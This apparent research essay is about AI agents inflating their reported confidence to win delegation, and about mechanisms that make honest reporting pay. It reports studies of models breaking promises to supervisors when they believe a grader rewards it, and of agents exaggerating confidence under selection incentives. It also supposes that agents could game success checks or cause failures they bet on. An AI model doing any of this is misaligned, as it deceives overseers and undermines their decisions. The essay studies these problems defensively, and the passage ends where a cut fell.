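Training could lead agents to overstate their confidence. Developers adjust models toward outputs that users or automated graders score highly, so if confident agents get better scores, training will favor confident reports. As Arghal and colleagues point out, nobody has to intend this, and earlier research found that training on human feedback can produce manipulative and flattering behavior.

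There is also direct evidence that training can make a model act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved partway through training, before any safety training. They trained two copies of the same version, each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

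| Version of the model | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty thus depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. On 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training.

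However, a model can want a grader's approval without wanting autonomy. A model that seeks reward would inflate its confidence if it believed graders like confident answers, but would report accurately if it believed they check reports against outcomes. Højmark and colleagues also distinguish models that pursue approval for its own sake from models that use it to gain something else, such as future influence. Only the second kind would have a stake in autonomy itself, and their test can't show which kind a model is.

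An agent may have no stake in being trusted, because the trust it earns in one conversation brings it nothing in the next unless it keeps a memory. In the Confidence Game, the fee, the second round and the strategic role all came from the prompt. The o3 versions had not had the safety training that might have changed their behavior. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study were overconfident by 34 to 55 percentage points even though they had no stake in the answer, so a high confidence report is weak evidence that an agent has a motive to inflate it.

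Training can leave a model with a habit of sounding sure even if the model has no lasting interests. But if it sounds equally sure when nothing depends on its answer, the habit counts as overconfidence rather than strategic inflation, and a supervisor can correct it using past outcomes. The evidence so far suggests that overconfidence is widespread and that agents inflate their confidence when a prompt gives them an incentive to. It is still unclear whether current agents do this without such a prompt.

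To distinguish strategic inflation from overconfidence, researchers could ask agents to rate the same plans under different consequences, without telling them to be strategic. Inflation would grow with the stake, while overconfidence would stay the same. But a capable model may recognize the test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preferences openly, one model, GPT-5.5, treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

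Their own method could avoid this problem. One copy of a model would learn from documents that supervisors give more autonomy to confident agents, while its developers want accurate reports. Another copy would learn the same with the two parties' preferences swapped. Both would then rate plans whose outcomes the researchers already know. If the copies gave the same ratings, any excess confidence would be honest error, and a difference between them would measure inflation. The documents have to give the two parties conflicting preferences, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models attributed it to the others too.

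Repeating the test on versions of the model from different stages of training would show whether training created the stake. The plans in the test should resemble the supervisor's own, because a model may consider rewards in coding tasks like those it trained on but ignore them in ordinary conversation.

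## Scoring rules and payments that make honest reports the best choice

A supervisor could try to remove the incentive to inflate confidence instead of trying to detect inflation. A proper scoring rule can't do this alone, because an agent that gains from being trusted may accept a slightly lower score to have work delegated to it.

### Why a small lie pays near the threshold

Suppose the supervisor consults one agent and delegates if the agent reports at least 0.95. Whatever it decides, the supervisor later learns whether the plan would have worked. It pays the agent a weight w times 1 − (report − outcome)², which is the Brier score turned around so that higher is better. Overstating by d then costs the agent w × d² on average. If delegation is worth b to the agent, in the same units as the score, a lie just large enough to reach the threshold pays when

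b > w × d²

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* that, however small the stake and however large the weight on the penalty, an agent does better by lying for some private estimates just below the threshold. The agent gains its whole stake once its report reaches the threshold, while the penalty for lying shrinks with the square of the lie's size.

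With a weight of 1 and a stake of 0.05, an agent with a private estimate of 0.73 must overstate by 0.22 to reach the threshold. The lie costs it 0.0484, slightly less than the stake.

| | Reports 0.73, supervisor refuses | Reports 0.95, supervisor delegates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected score | 0.8029 | 0.7545 |
| Score plus stake | 0.8029 | 0.8045 |
| Score plus stake, after the supervisor deducts the stake | 0.8029 | 0.7545 |

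The same agent would report 0.95 for every plan in which its private confidence is between about 0.73 and 0.95. At the lower end, delegating the migration has an expected loss of $27,000, compared with $5,000 for using the staff.

The largest lie that benefits the agent is √(b/w), so the supervisor must quadruple the weight to halve it. With a weight of 100, the largest lie is 0.022, and the worst plan the agent could get past the threshold would have a 0.928 chance of success. Delegating that plan would cost only about $2,200 more than using the staff. A heavily weighted score can therefore limit the supervisor's losses without making the agent honest.

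An agent can lose less by lying when it is part of a panel. In the earlier case, five agents have no evidence beyond the base rate of 0.70, and the supervisor treats their reports as independent. Suppose each agent gains 0.05 if the supervisor delegates. An agent that expects the others to be honest would have to report 0.95 to change the decision. It would lose 0.0625 by doing so, which is more than it would gain, so it stays honest too. But if it expects each of the others to report about 0.78, it can secure delegation by also reporting 0.78, and it loses only 0.0064. Honesty by all five and a small exaggeration by all five are therefore both stable, but the agents earn more by exaggerating.

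### Deducting the stake from the payment

Boutilier proposes a compensation rule, which works in three steps:

1. The supervisor chooses a proper scoring rule.
2. It works out what the agent gains from each possible decision.
3. It pays the agent its score minus the agent's gain from the decision actually taken.

The agent still receives its stake from the decision, but the deduction cancels that stake, so the agent's total is the proper score. In the last row of the table, the lie that gained 0.0016 now loses 0.0484.

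Boutilier proves that a payment makes honest reporting the best choice in this setting only if it equals a proper score minus the agent's gain from the decision. The supervisor doesn't have to reveal its threshold. If it promises to deduct whatever the agent gains from the decision, the agent has no reason to guess the threshold. Keeping the threshold secret without making the deduction weakens the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it.

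The agent must also be willing to take part. If it expects the supervisor to delegate anyway, it may do better by giving no forecast and keeping its stake. To prevent this, the supervisor must pay enough that an honest agent's expected total is at least what it would get from its favorite decision. That can be expensive when the supervisor and agent want opposite things, so Boutilier advises consulting experts whose stakes are small or whose interests match the decision-maker's. When several interested experts revise a forecast in turn, the subsidy needed to keep them all participating grows in proportion to their number.

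The supervisor may know only that the agent's gain from each decision lies within an interval of width δ. Boutilier shows that if the supervisor deducts an estimate chosen from that interval, the agent can gain at most 2δ by lying, because the supervisor might underestimate the gain from one decision and overestimate the gain from another. The limit is δ if the supervisor always uses the same point of each interval, such as the midpoint. The size of the most profitable lie is at most √(4δ/m), or √(2δ/m) if the supervisor always uses the same point, where m measures how sharply the scoring rule punishes errors. For the Brier reward with a weight of 1, m is 2.

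The largest possible lie shrinks only with the square root of the interval's width, so narrowing the interval from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces the largest lie from 0.22 to 0.10. To keep lies below 0.01, the supervisor would have to know the stake to within 0.0001. Because a lie harms the supervisor only if it changes the decision, the supervisor can manage with less precision by choosing a scoring rule that punishes errors most heavily near 0.95. The supervisor could also ask the agents about their stakes. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) describes an auction model in which participants have reason to reveal their preferences as well as their predictions.

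### Charging an agent for displacing others

A supervisor often has to choose among agents as well as decide whether to trust one. Zhou and colleagues study a platform that ranks agents by their reported confidence and selects the top few. Their Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism adds two elements to Boutilier's rule, a charge for displacing other agents and a credit for real success. Each agent receives:

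payment = − benefit of selection − displacement charge + (success credit + weight × score) / audit probability

The platform pays an agent the success credit and the score only if it audits the agent's work by checking the true outcome. It fixes the audit probability before the agents report, and it may audit agents it didn't select. If it audits 30% of the work, it divides these payments by 0.30, so each audited agent receives about 3.3 times as much. On average, every agent gets what it would have received if the platform had checked everything.

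The displacement charge is the value the other agents lose because an agent takes part, calculated from their reports. Suppose there is one job, worth 1 if it succeeds. An agent privately believes it has a 0.60 chance of succeeding, and its only rival reports 0.70. If the agent claims 0.75, it takes the job from the rival and pays a charge of 0.70. Its expected success credit is 0.60, so it loses 0.10 on the job, and its expected score falls by another 0.0225. Under Boutilier's rule, it would lose only the 0.0225.

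The charge matters most for small lies. If the agent's private estimate were 0.69 and it claimed 0.71, its score would fall by only 0.0004, but it would lose 0.01 by taking the job. The score is still necessary because the charge and the credit only determine which agents the platform should select. Without a score, every report that leads to the same selection pays equally well. In one example, an agent with a private estimate of 0.165 could have reported anything from 0.01 to 0.36 without changing its pay.

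Zhou and colleagues prove that when all the parts are used together, an agent's single best choice is to report its private estimate, whatever the other agents report.

### How language models responded

Zhou and colleagues tested whether incentives change reported confidence by giving six agents 200 web-search tasks. Two agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and four on smaller Qwen3 models. The researchers fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked for its confidence again under different payoffs. The platform would select the two agents that reported the highest confidence.

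| Payoff described to the agents | Change in average confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (neutral question) | 0 | 0% |
| Benefit from selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Benefit from selection plus a Brier reward | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The Brier reward cut the average exaggeration by two thirds, but about half of the agents whose initial confidence was too low for selection still reported enough confidence to be selected. Selection was worth 1, as much as the whole range of the Brier reward, so agents gained from nearly any exaggeration that got them selected. A smaller benefit would probably have led fewer agents to exaggerate.

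In another test, the agents could call a calculator that listed the expected payoff of each possible report. It didn't mark the best one, and the agents made the final choice.

| Payment rule, with calculator | Average distance from initial confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff | Same selection as from initial confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier reward only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
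| Boutilier's compensation rule | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both compensated rules nearly eliminated the distortion. Under the plain Brier reward, more agents crossed the cutoff with the calculator than without it. This suggests that a flawed rule is more dangerous when agents can work out what a lie would earn, although the two tests used different instructions.

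The results for the compensated rules are weaker evidence than they look. The calculator did the difficult part, so an agent only had to pick the largest number from a list. The researchers didn't test these rules without the calculator, so the experiment doesn't show that unaided models would report honestly under such payments. The "private estimate" was also just the confidence the model had stated earlier.

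Boutilier's simpler rule led to the right selection more often in this test. The displacement charge helped when agents calculated their payoffs imprecisely. In simulations where a program chose each agent's best-paying report, moderate noise in the calculated payoffs changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under Boutilier's rule and 11.2% under the new mechanism. With exact calculations, both rules always produced the right selection. But when the platform misjudged the benefit of selection by 5%, the new mechanism produced the right selection only 46.5% of the time, and Boutilier's rule about 15%.

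Similar simulations on 50 database faults suggest how much dishonest reports can worsen the choice of diagnoses. Six specialist agents had diagnosed each fault, and the platform could pursue two of the diagnoses. When the program chose the reports that paid best under the plain Brier reward, the two selected diagnoses met the benchmark's standard for success in 62.7% of cases. Under the new mechanism, they did so in 90.7%. No language model chose the reports, so these figures measure the incentives that each rule creates.

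### The conditions behind the guarantee

The proof that honest reporting is the best choice requires the platform to control the benefit of selection and know its exact size. The agents must care only about their average payoff in the current round, and they must not collude. They must also finish their work before they report, because the mechanism rewards honest confidence in a given plan but doesn't stop an agent from changing the plan. Audits must not depend on the reports. If any benefit of selection remains uncompensated, an agent close enough to the cutoff can gain by lying.

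The supervisor of the migration would struggle to meet these conditions, because part of an agent's stake is the autonomy it expects to gain later, and no one knows how much the agent values that autonomy. The proof leaves out future benefits like the second round of the Confidence Game.

Rare audits also make payments erratic. When the platform audited each agent with 10% probability, it audited nobody in more than half of the rounds. Compared with full auditing, the variance of payments was 15 times as high in the search tasks and 30 times as high in the database tasks. A risk-averse agent, or one that learns from only a few rounds, might not respond to the average payment.

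### When only delegated plans have outcomes

The example with a stake of 0.05 assumed that the supervisor always learns the outcome. If the supervisor scores only the plans it delegates, a proper score can give even an agent with no stake a reason to misreport. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the squared error, and the agent gets nothing when the supervisor refuses. An agent with a private estimate of 0.50 would be refused if it reported honestly, but it can expect 0.55 by claiming 0.95. If the squared error is instead a penalty, an agent with a private estimate of 0.96 expects to lose about 0.04 by reporting honestly and nothing by reporting a confidence low enough that the supervisor refuses.

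This problem arises in decision markets, where experts forecast the result of each possible action and the decision-maker then chooses one. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's current forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. The company pays experts for improving the forecast of whichever option it chooses.

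If the expert is honest, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and she can expect to earn 2/9. She has no stake in solar energy apart from the one the payment rule creates. Othman and Sandholm first analyzed this problem formally in 2010 and showed that no scoring rule can prevent such lies in a market where the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast.

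The solution is to give every action some chance of being chosen and divide the score by that chance. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If any question might be graded, and unlikely questions count for more, students have reason to prepare for them all.

The supervisor can combine this with Boutilier's deduction. Suppose it delegates a plan with probability π, which is close to 1 for a good forecast and small for a poor one. If it delegates, it pays the agent score/π minus the stake, and otherwise it pays nothing. The agent's expected total is

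π × (score/π − stake + stake) = score

This no longer depends on the decision, so the agent can't gain by influencing it.

The drawback is that the supervisor must sometimes carry out plans it would rather refuse. Suppose it delegates 1% of the plans that have a 0.70 chance of success. Each delegation costs $25,000 more on average than using the staff, or $250 per such plan considered. The supervisor must also multiply the delegated plans' scores by 100. Delegating only 0.1% of these plans lowers the cost per plan considered to $25 but requires multiplying the scores by 1,000. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), prove that any market with strict incentives for honesty faces this trade-off. As the chance of taking some action approaches zero, the largest possible payment grows without limit.

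*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that the experts don't need to know the exact probabilities, but they must trust that every action could really happen. It is hard to believe that a supervisor might approve a plan that could destroy its records. Boutilier also suggests choosing randomly to smooth out the jump at the threshold, which would again lead to some bad decisions.

When there is only one expert, Chen and colleagues avoid randomizing by having the decision-maker ask for a recommendation instead of a forecast and pay the expert a share of the results. In the migration example, the supervisor could give an agent 1% of whatever delegation saves or loses compared with using the staff. The agent would earn $50 for a success and lose $950 for a failure. It breaks even at a 0.95 chance of success, so it recommends delegation only when the supervisor would want it.

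A stake still distorts the recommendation, but in proportion to its size. If delegation itself is worth $20 to the agent, it recommends any plan with a chance above 0.93. The agent must also be able to lose $950, and the supervisor learns only which side of the threshold the private estimate is on, not how far from it. Chen and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to several experts.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of a related outcome that the decision-maker can observe no matter which option it chooses. For example, before deciding on the migration, the supervisor could ask each agent to predict the result of a new rehearsal, then run the rehearsal and score the predictions. This gives the agents a reason to predict the rehearsal accurately, but whether it helps with the migration depends on how closely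 the two resemble each other.

### When nobody ever sees the outcome

Some questions have no outcome to score, or one that would cost too much to check. For these, peer prediction pays agents according to how their reports compare with those of other agents. If the others report honestly, an agent's own evidence is often its best guide to what they will report, so honest reporting can be an equilibrium.

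The weakness is that agents can also agree on something worthless. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade one another's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but anyone can see its length and grammatical mistakes at a glance. If the other students grade by those features, a student who does the same will agree with them more often than one who reads the essay carefully.

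More elaborate rules reward two agents for agreeing about the same plan but deduct for how often their answers match across different plans, because that much agreement would occur anyway. Suppose half of all plans will succeed, and half have tidy documentation, which is unrelated to success.

| How two agents answer | Agreement on the same plan | Agreement on different plans | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
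| Always "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| By separate evidence that is right 80% of the time | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| "Yes" if the documentation is tidy | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The deduction removes the reward for always saying yes. But agents earn nearly three times as much for judging plans by their documentation as for using real evidence.

Gao and colleagues prove that no rule can fully solve this problem if it relies only on the reports and must work without knowledge of how the agents' information is distributed. Such a rule can't distinguish the information it is meant to collect from other information the agents share. Students would have to agree on a cue such as essay length, whereas models trained on much the same text may respond to the same cues without coordinating. Models can also make the same sincere mistake, which peer prediction would reward as honest and informative.

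If the supervisor can check a few outcomes, Gao and colleagues suggest a simpler payment scheme. With some probability, the supervisor compares an agent's report with a trusted evaluation and pays for accuracy, and otherwise it pays a fixed amount. Honest work is then the best choice whatever the other agents do. They prove that this scheme needs fewer checks than a large class of rules that combine checks with peer prediction. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that the proof's assumptions rule out any benefit from peer prediction, but it accepts that many real settings have shared cues that take little effort to observe. A fixed payment does not offset an agent's stake in being trusted, so a supervisor whose agents want autonomy would still need to deduct that stake.

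Many peer prediction rules also assume that each agent has seen one of two signals, such as "good" or "bad", and only needs to report which. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) studies agents whose evidence is a number but who must answer "high" or "low". Rules that reward honesty in the two-signal case generally fail to do so here. For example, an agent asked whether a plan's chance of success is above 0.95 may be paid more if it uses a different cutoff.

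There is some encouraging evidence from language models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used a separate model, the expert, to measure how much one participant's answer helps predict another's. The score is

log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

where the expert supplies both probabilities. An answer scores well if it makes the other participants' answers easier to predict. The researchers took a model with 8 billion parameters that earlier training had made deceptive, and retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. By contrast, when models judged answers directly, they did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

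The method could therefore help a weak supervisor assess stronger agents, but its guarantee depends on conditions that a panel with a shared stake may not meet. The proof assumes that each participant's honest answer is its only private information, so it doesn't cover shared cues that participants can pick up with little effort. It also assumes that participants and experts start from the same beliefs about how answers are related, though Qiu and colleagues show that a large and varied pool can make up for differences in those beliefs. Finally, it assumes that the participants' only payoff is their score. If each of them also gains when the supervisor delegates, "yes" can become the answer that best predicts all the others.

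### What counts as payment for an AI agent

All these rules assume that the agent responds to payment. A person can be paid in money, but an AI agent's payment could be a reward during training, more work in the future, or just a number in a prompt.

A training reward is the closest equivalent to money. Training makes high-scoring behavior more likely, so the rules can work even if the model has no desire to be paid. Qiu and colleagues use peer prediction payments as training rewards, and *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses payoffs from decision markets to train simple learning agents. A developer also knows every part of the reward, so it can deduct any bonus for being selected exactly or leave it out.

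However, a developer can't deduct a stake it doesn't know about, such as a grader's unnoticed preference for confident answers. Random audits may also cause trouble because they make payments large and rare. If the developer audits 1% of cases, multiplies the scores by 100 and then caps every reward at 10 to keep training stable, almost every audited report earns the cap, so accuracy barely affects the reward.

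A supervisor that uses another company's model usually can't train it. It can reward accurate agents with more work, but that gives them more autonomy, which is what they inflate their confidence to get. To cancel the benefit of one delegated job, it would have to withhold later work of equal value, even from an agent that did the job well. Such rewards also make agents care about future rounds, while the proof for the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism assumes they don't.

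The models in Zhou and colleagues' tests changed their reports even though the payoffs were only described in a prompt. Models may do this because they have learned to follow instructions, or because training has taught them to look for whatever earns a reward. If a model inflates its confidence only because the prompt mentions a benefit, the supervisor can do without a compensation rule by leaving out the benefit and asking for the probability before saying how it will use the answer. That won't work if the model has learned from training or past use that confident agents get more autonomy, because it can infer the purpose of the question without being told.

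## Resistance to manipulation: prediction markets, medians and dishonest minorities

A supervisor that doesn't know what each agent gains from being trusted can't cancel that gain with a payment. It can still combine the reports using a method that resists manipulation, which means that dishonest agents either can't move the result far or lose a lot by doing so.

Resistance to manipulation is different from accuracy. Agents can't manipulate a supervisor who ignores them and always uses the base rate of 0.70, but that supervisor learns nothing about any particular plan. Averaging log odds has worked well on honest forecasts, but a single agent can raise the average as high as it likes by reporting a probability close enough to 1.

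### Why a manipulator might leave the price intact

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. Suppose contracts on the migration trade at $0.68, the price the evidence supports, and an agent that wants delegation buys until the price reaches $0.90. Anyone who knows the evidence can then sell contracts for $0.90 that are worth $0.68 on average. Traders who take this profit push the price back down, at the manipulator's expense.

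Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, model this argument with a manipulator who wants the price to be near some target. Other traders are unsure of the target but know its average. If they expect the manipulator to buy 10 contracts and see net purchases of 25, they treat only the other 15 as possible news. The average target therefore has no effect on the price. Uncertainty about the target can improve the price's accuracy, because unpredictable trades make it more profitable to be well informed.

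*Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post defending this result, concedes that an individual purchase can still mislead, because the price rises if other traders think the buyer may know something. It claims only that prices become more accurate on average when traders know that manipulators may be present, because more traders then collect information. This gives little assurance to a supervisor about to risk $100,000 on one plan, since the price for that plan may still be misleading.

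### Laboratory markets and election betting

*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes the standard laboratory test, which comes from Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006). Each contract paid one of three amounts. Half of the traders knew one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the other half knew the second, so their combined information revealed the answer. In some sessions, certain traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders knew the direction of this bias and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed.

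In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) looked for the same effect in real election markets. On October 15, 2004, a single trader on the TradeSports exchange drove the implied chance of President Bush's re-election from 54% to 10% within minutes. The price recovered in less than an hour. The attack used about $20,000 and drew national press coverage. A full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* would have cost $200,000, so the attack may have been worth the money if the trader wanted publicity more than a lasting change in the price.

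Rhode and Strumpf also ran an experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential campaign. They made 11 rounds of trades, choosing the direction at random and spending $3,116 in total, about 2% of all the money traded. Prices moved by about 4% in the first half hour. Half of the change disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve.

Iowa had two linked markets, one on who would win the most votes and one on the candidates' vote shares. When the researchers traded in only one, the other barely moved, which suggests that traders didn't see the purchases as news. When the researchers traded in both, as someone with real information might, the effect lasted about a day. A supervisor could similarly ask agents for related estimates, such as the chance of success and the number of damaged records. A manipulator would then have to distort all the answers consistently.

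### When manipulation succeeds

The manipulators in the 2006 laboratory markets lost money on bad trades, which limited how hard they tried to manipulate the market. Deck and colleagues removed that limit. In their experiment, eight traders each received a clue about which of two events would occur, and each clue was right two thirds of the time. Manipulators knew the true event. They earned money only when forecasters watching the market bet on the wrong event, so trading losses cost them nothing.

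These manipulators stopped the market from combining the clues and misled the forecasters. Unaccepted offers to buy and sell remained informative, because the manipulators mainly distorted completed trades. The researchers deliberately favored the manipulators and ran only one session for each version of the market, so the experiment shows that manipulation can work but doesn't measure how often it would. A market's resistance seems to depend on how much more the manipulators stand to gain than they lose by trading.

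Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found that people making decisions from market prices used too little of the information in them when manipulators were present. Suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating the price.

The largest field experiment is evidence against the idea that other traders quickly undo a manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, traded on Manifold, a site whose users bet with a currency they could convert into charitable donations. In each of 817 markets, they randomly raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 points or left it alone.

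| Time since the push | Gap between markets pushed up and markets pushed down |
| --- | --- |
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the effect remained after two months. In markets with an above-median number of traders, prices reversed 33% of the change in the first week, compared with 17% in other markets. An outside estimate also gives traders a reason to doubt the price. Where the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, prices reversed 47% of the change in the first week, compared with 23% elsewhere, although that difference could be due to chance.

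Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market where moving the price would cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, worth $2 in donations, so traders could gain little by correcting the price. A follow-up in 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars also found lasting effects over the six days it measured. Prices there seemed to recover faster, but the sample was too small to be sure.

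These results are compatible with the Iowa results. Iowa had about a thousand active traders in a heavily publicized race, while the average Manifold market in the experiment had 27. A change of 5 points is also easier to mistake for a reasonable difference of opinion than a fall from 54% to 10%. A market of five agents betting on a database migration would be smaller than almost any of these, and an inflated price in it could look just as plausible.

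### A market for the migration

Five agents are too few to keep a market supplied with buyers and sellers, so the supervisor would probably use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade. The logarithmic version rewards each trader for improving on the previous price, using the logarithmic score. An agent that moves the price from p to p′ receives:

- b × ln(p′ / p) if the plan succeeds;
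- b × ln((1 − p′) / (1 − p)) if the plan fails.

The number b is the market's liquidity. The larger it is, the more an agent must risk to move the price.

Suppose b is 100, and a failure of this smaller migration would cost only $50,000, which lowers the threshold for delegation to 0.90. The price is 0.68, which is also the true chance of success. An agent that pushes the price to 0.90 gains 28 units if the plan succeeds and loses 116 if it fails:

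0.68 × 28.0 − 0.32 × 116.3 = −18.2

The agent that pushes the price therefore loses 18 units on average. Another agent that moves the price back to 0.68 takes the opposite bet and gains the same amount on average.

Whether an agent will push the price up, and whether it will correct someone else's push, both depend on how much it values delegation. An agent that values delegation at 10 units wouldn't give up 18 units to obtain it. If it found the price at 0.90, it would correct it, giving up 10 units of autonomy to earn 18. An agent that values delegation at 25 units would accept the 18-unit loss to push the price up, and would leave an inflated price alone. If all five agents value delegation at more than 18 units, any of them might manipulate the price and none will correct it.

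Raising the liquidity, b, to 1,000 raises both amounts to 182 units, but the supervisor has to fund the market maker. With a starting price of 0.50, the supervisor can lose at most b × ln 2, so its maximum loss rises from 69 units to 693. Chen, Gao and colleagues analyzed such markets when a trader also has an incentive outside the market. If that incentive is large enough, trades no longer distinguish traders with different information.

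Even without a shared stake, a wrong price may go uncorrected because no agent knows it is wrong. If all five agents dismiss the same warning and privately put the plan at 0.90, none of them expects to profit by selling at that price. An agent that knows better may also change its mind when it sees the price. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, a market of 11 traders who kept their own beliefs undid about 40% of a push on the price, while traders who adopted the market price undid none of it. Language models are open to such influence, since the agents in Huang and colleagues' study sometimes abandoned right answers after seeing other agents' answers.

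The better-informed agent also needs a budget to bet with. In this example, limited budgets help the supervisor because correcting the price from 0.90 to 0.68 risks only 28 units, while the original push from 0.68 to 0.90 risks 116. An agent that can lose at most 50 units can move the price from 0.68 only to 0.81, but three such agents working together can move it to 0.93.

Finally, the supervisor has to pay out on plans it refuses. If it cancels those bets, an agent whose correction causes a refusal earns nothing, which is the problem with decision markets described in the previous section. An agent could also push the price up just before trading closes, leaving no time for a correction. Closing the market at a random moment would make that harder.

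### Changing the outcome instead of the price

Traders can also profit by influencing the event they are betting on. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied contracts on the site Polymarket that paid $1 if Bitcoin's price was higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. A trader holding such a contract could change which side won by buying or selling Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds.

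After Polymarket launched the contract in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each window. Part of the resulting price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, which wouldn't happen if the trades reflected real news. The researchers classified the 10% of windows with the most unusual last-second trading as manipulated. A side that the market gave at least a 90% chance lost 1% of the time in normal windows, but 34% of the time when a last-second push ran against it.

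Dai and colleagues attribute $8.2 million of profit to 821 accounts. They identified the manipulators by their profits in those windows, so some may have been lucky. The best evidence comes from August 2026, when Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, soon taken over 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moved the result only a sixth as much. After that, pushes against the favored side succeeded no more often than they would have in a normal window.

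An AI agent that carries out a plan may have similar influence over whether the plan counts as a success. Suppose the supervisor counts the migration as successful if the new database passes a check at 6 a.m. An agent could restart a failing service at 5:59, pass the check and collect its reward. Counting the database's errors over the following week would make this harder, for the same reason that averaging the Bitcoin price made manipulation harder.

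Agents could also bet on failure and then cause it. In the market with a liquidity of 100, an agent that pushes the price from 0.68 down to 0.10 earns 103 units if the migration fails. The supervisor would probably refuse the plan at that price, but it might delegate if other agents pushed the price back up. An agent with access to the databases should therefore not be able to profit from failure.

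A market can be accurate because its traders have fixed the outcome. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two traders, Alice and Bob, who bet in turn and then each vote 0 or 1. Each has private information about how they ought to vote. The contract pays the average of their votes, and its price starts at 0.50.

If Bob is likely to trade, Alice doesn't use the price to report her information. With the logarithmic rule, when she expects Bob's information to favor 1, she moves the price to 0.80. Bob then moves it to 1, and both vote 1. For each unit of liquidity, Alice earns ln(0.80/0.50) = 0.47 and Bob earns ln(1/0.80) = 0.22. Alice stops at 0.80 because, at any higher price, Bob would earn more by moving the price to 0.50 and voting 0, which would make the average vote 0.50. When both vote 1, the final price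 predicts the outcome perfectly but reveals almost nothing about what either of them knew.

### Means and medians under attack

A supervisor who doesn't run a market can choose a pooling rule that limits how much a few agents can change the result. In the table below, the honest agents report 0.68 and the dishonest ones report 0.999. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest reports and averages the other three.

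| Dishonest agents out of five | Mean | Log-odds mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 |

One dishonest agent can raise the mean to at most 0.744, because no agent can report more than 1. The log-odds mean has no such limit, and a dishonest report of 0.999999 raises it to 0.97, enough for delegation even at the original threshold of 0.95. Extremizing is even more dangerous. If the supervisor uses the formula for independent evidence, with a base rate of 0.70, a single report of 0.999 raises the pooled probability to 0.9985. Capping every report at 0.99, for example, would limit the damage under both rules, but would also hide any real difference between 0.99 and 0.999.

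In the table, the median doesn't move until the dishonest agents are a majority, but only because the honest reports are identical. Suppose three honest agents report 0.55, 0.68 and 0.80, and two dishonest agents report 0.999. The median is then 0.80, the highest honest report. A dishonest minority can move the median within the range of the honest reports, but not outside it.

The median resists manipulation, but it also ignores agents that have rare but important information. Suppose four agents report 0.90, and the fifth honestly reports 0.05 because it has found that the migration will corrupt customer names. The mean falls to 0.73 and the log-odds mean to 0.76, but the median stays at 0.90. A dishonest agent trying to block the plan could also report 0.05, so no calculation using only the five numbers can distinguish the two cases. The supervisor should ask the fifth agent what it found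 before discarding its report.

### How many dishonest agents a panel can tolerate

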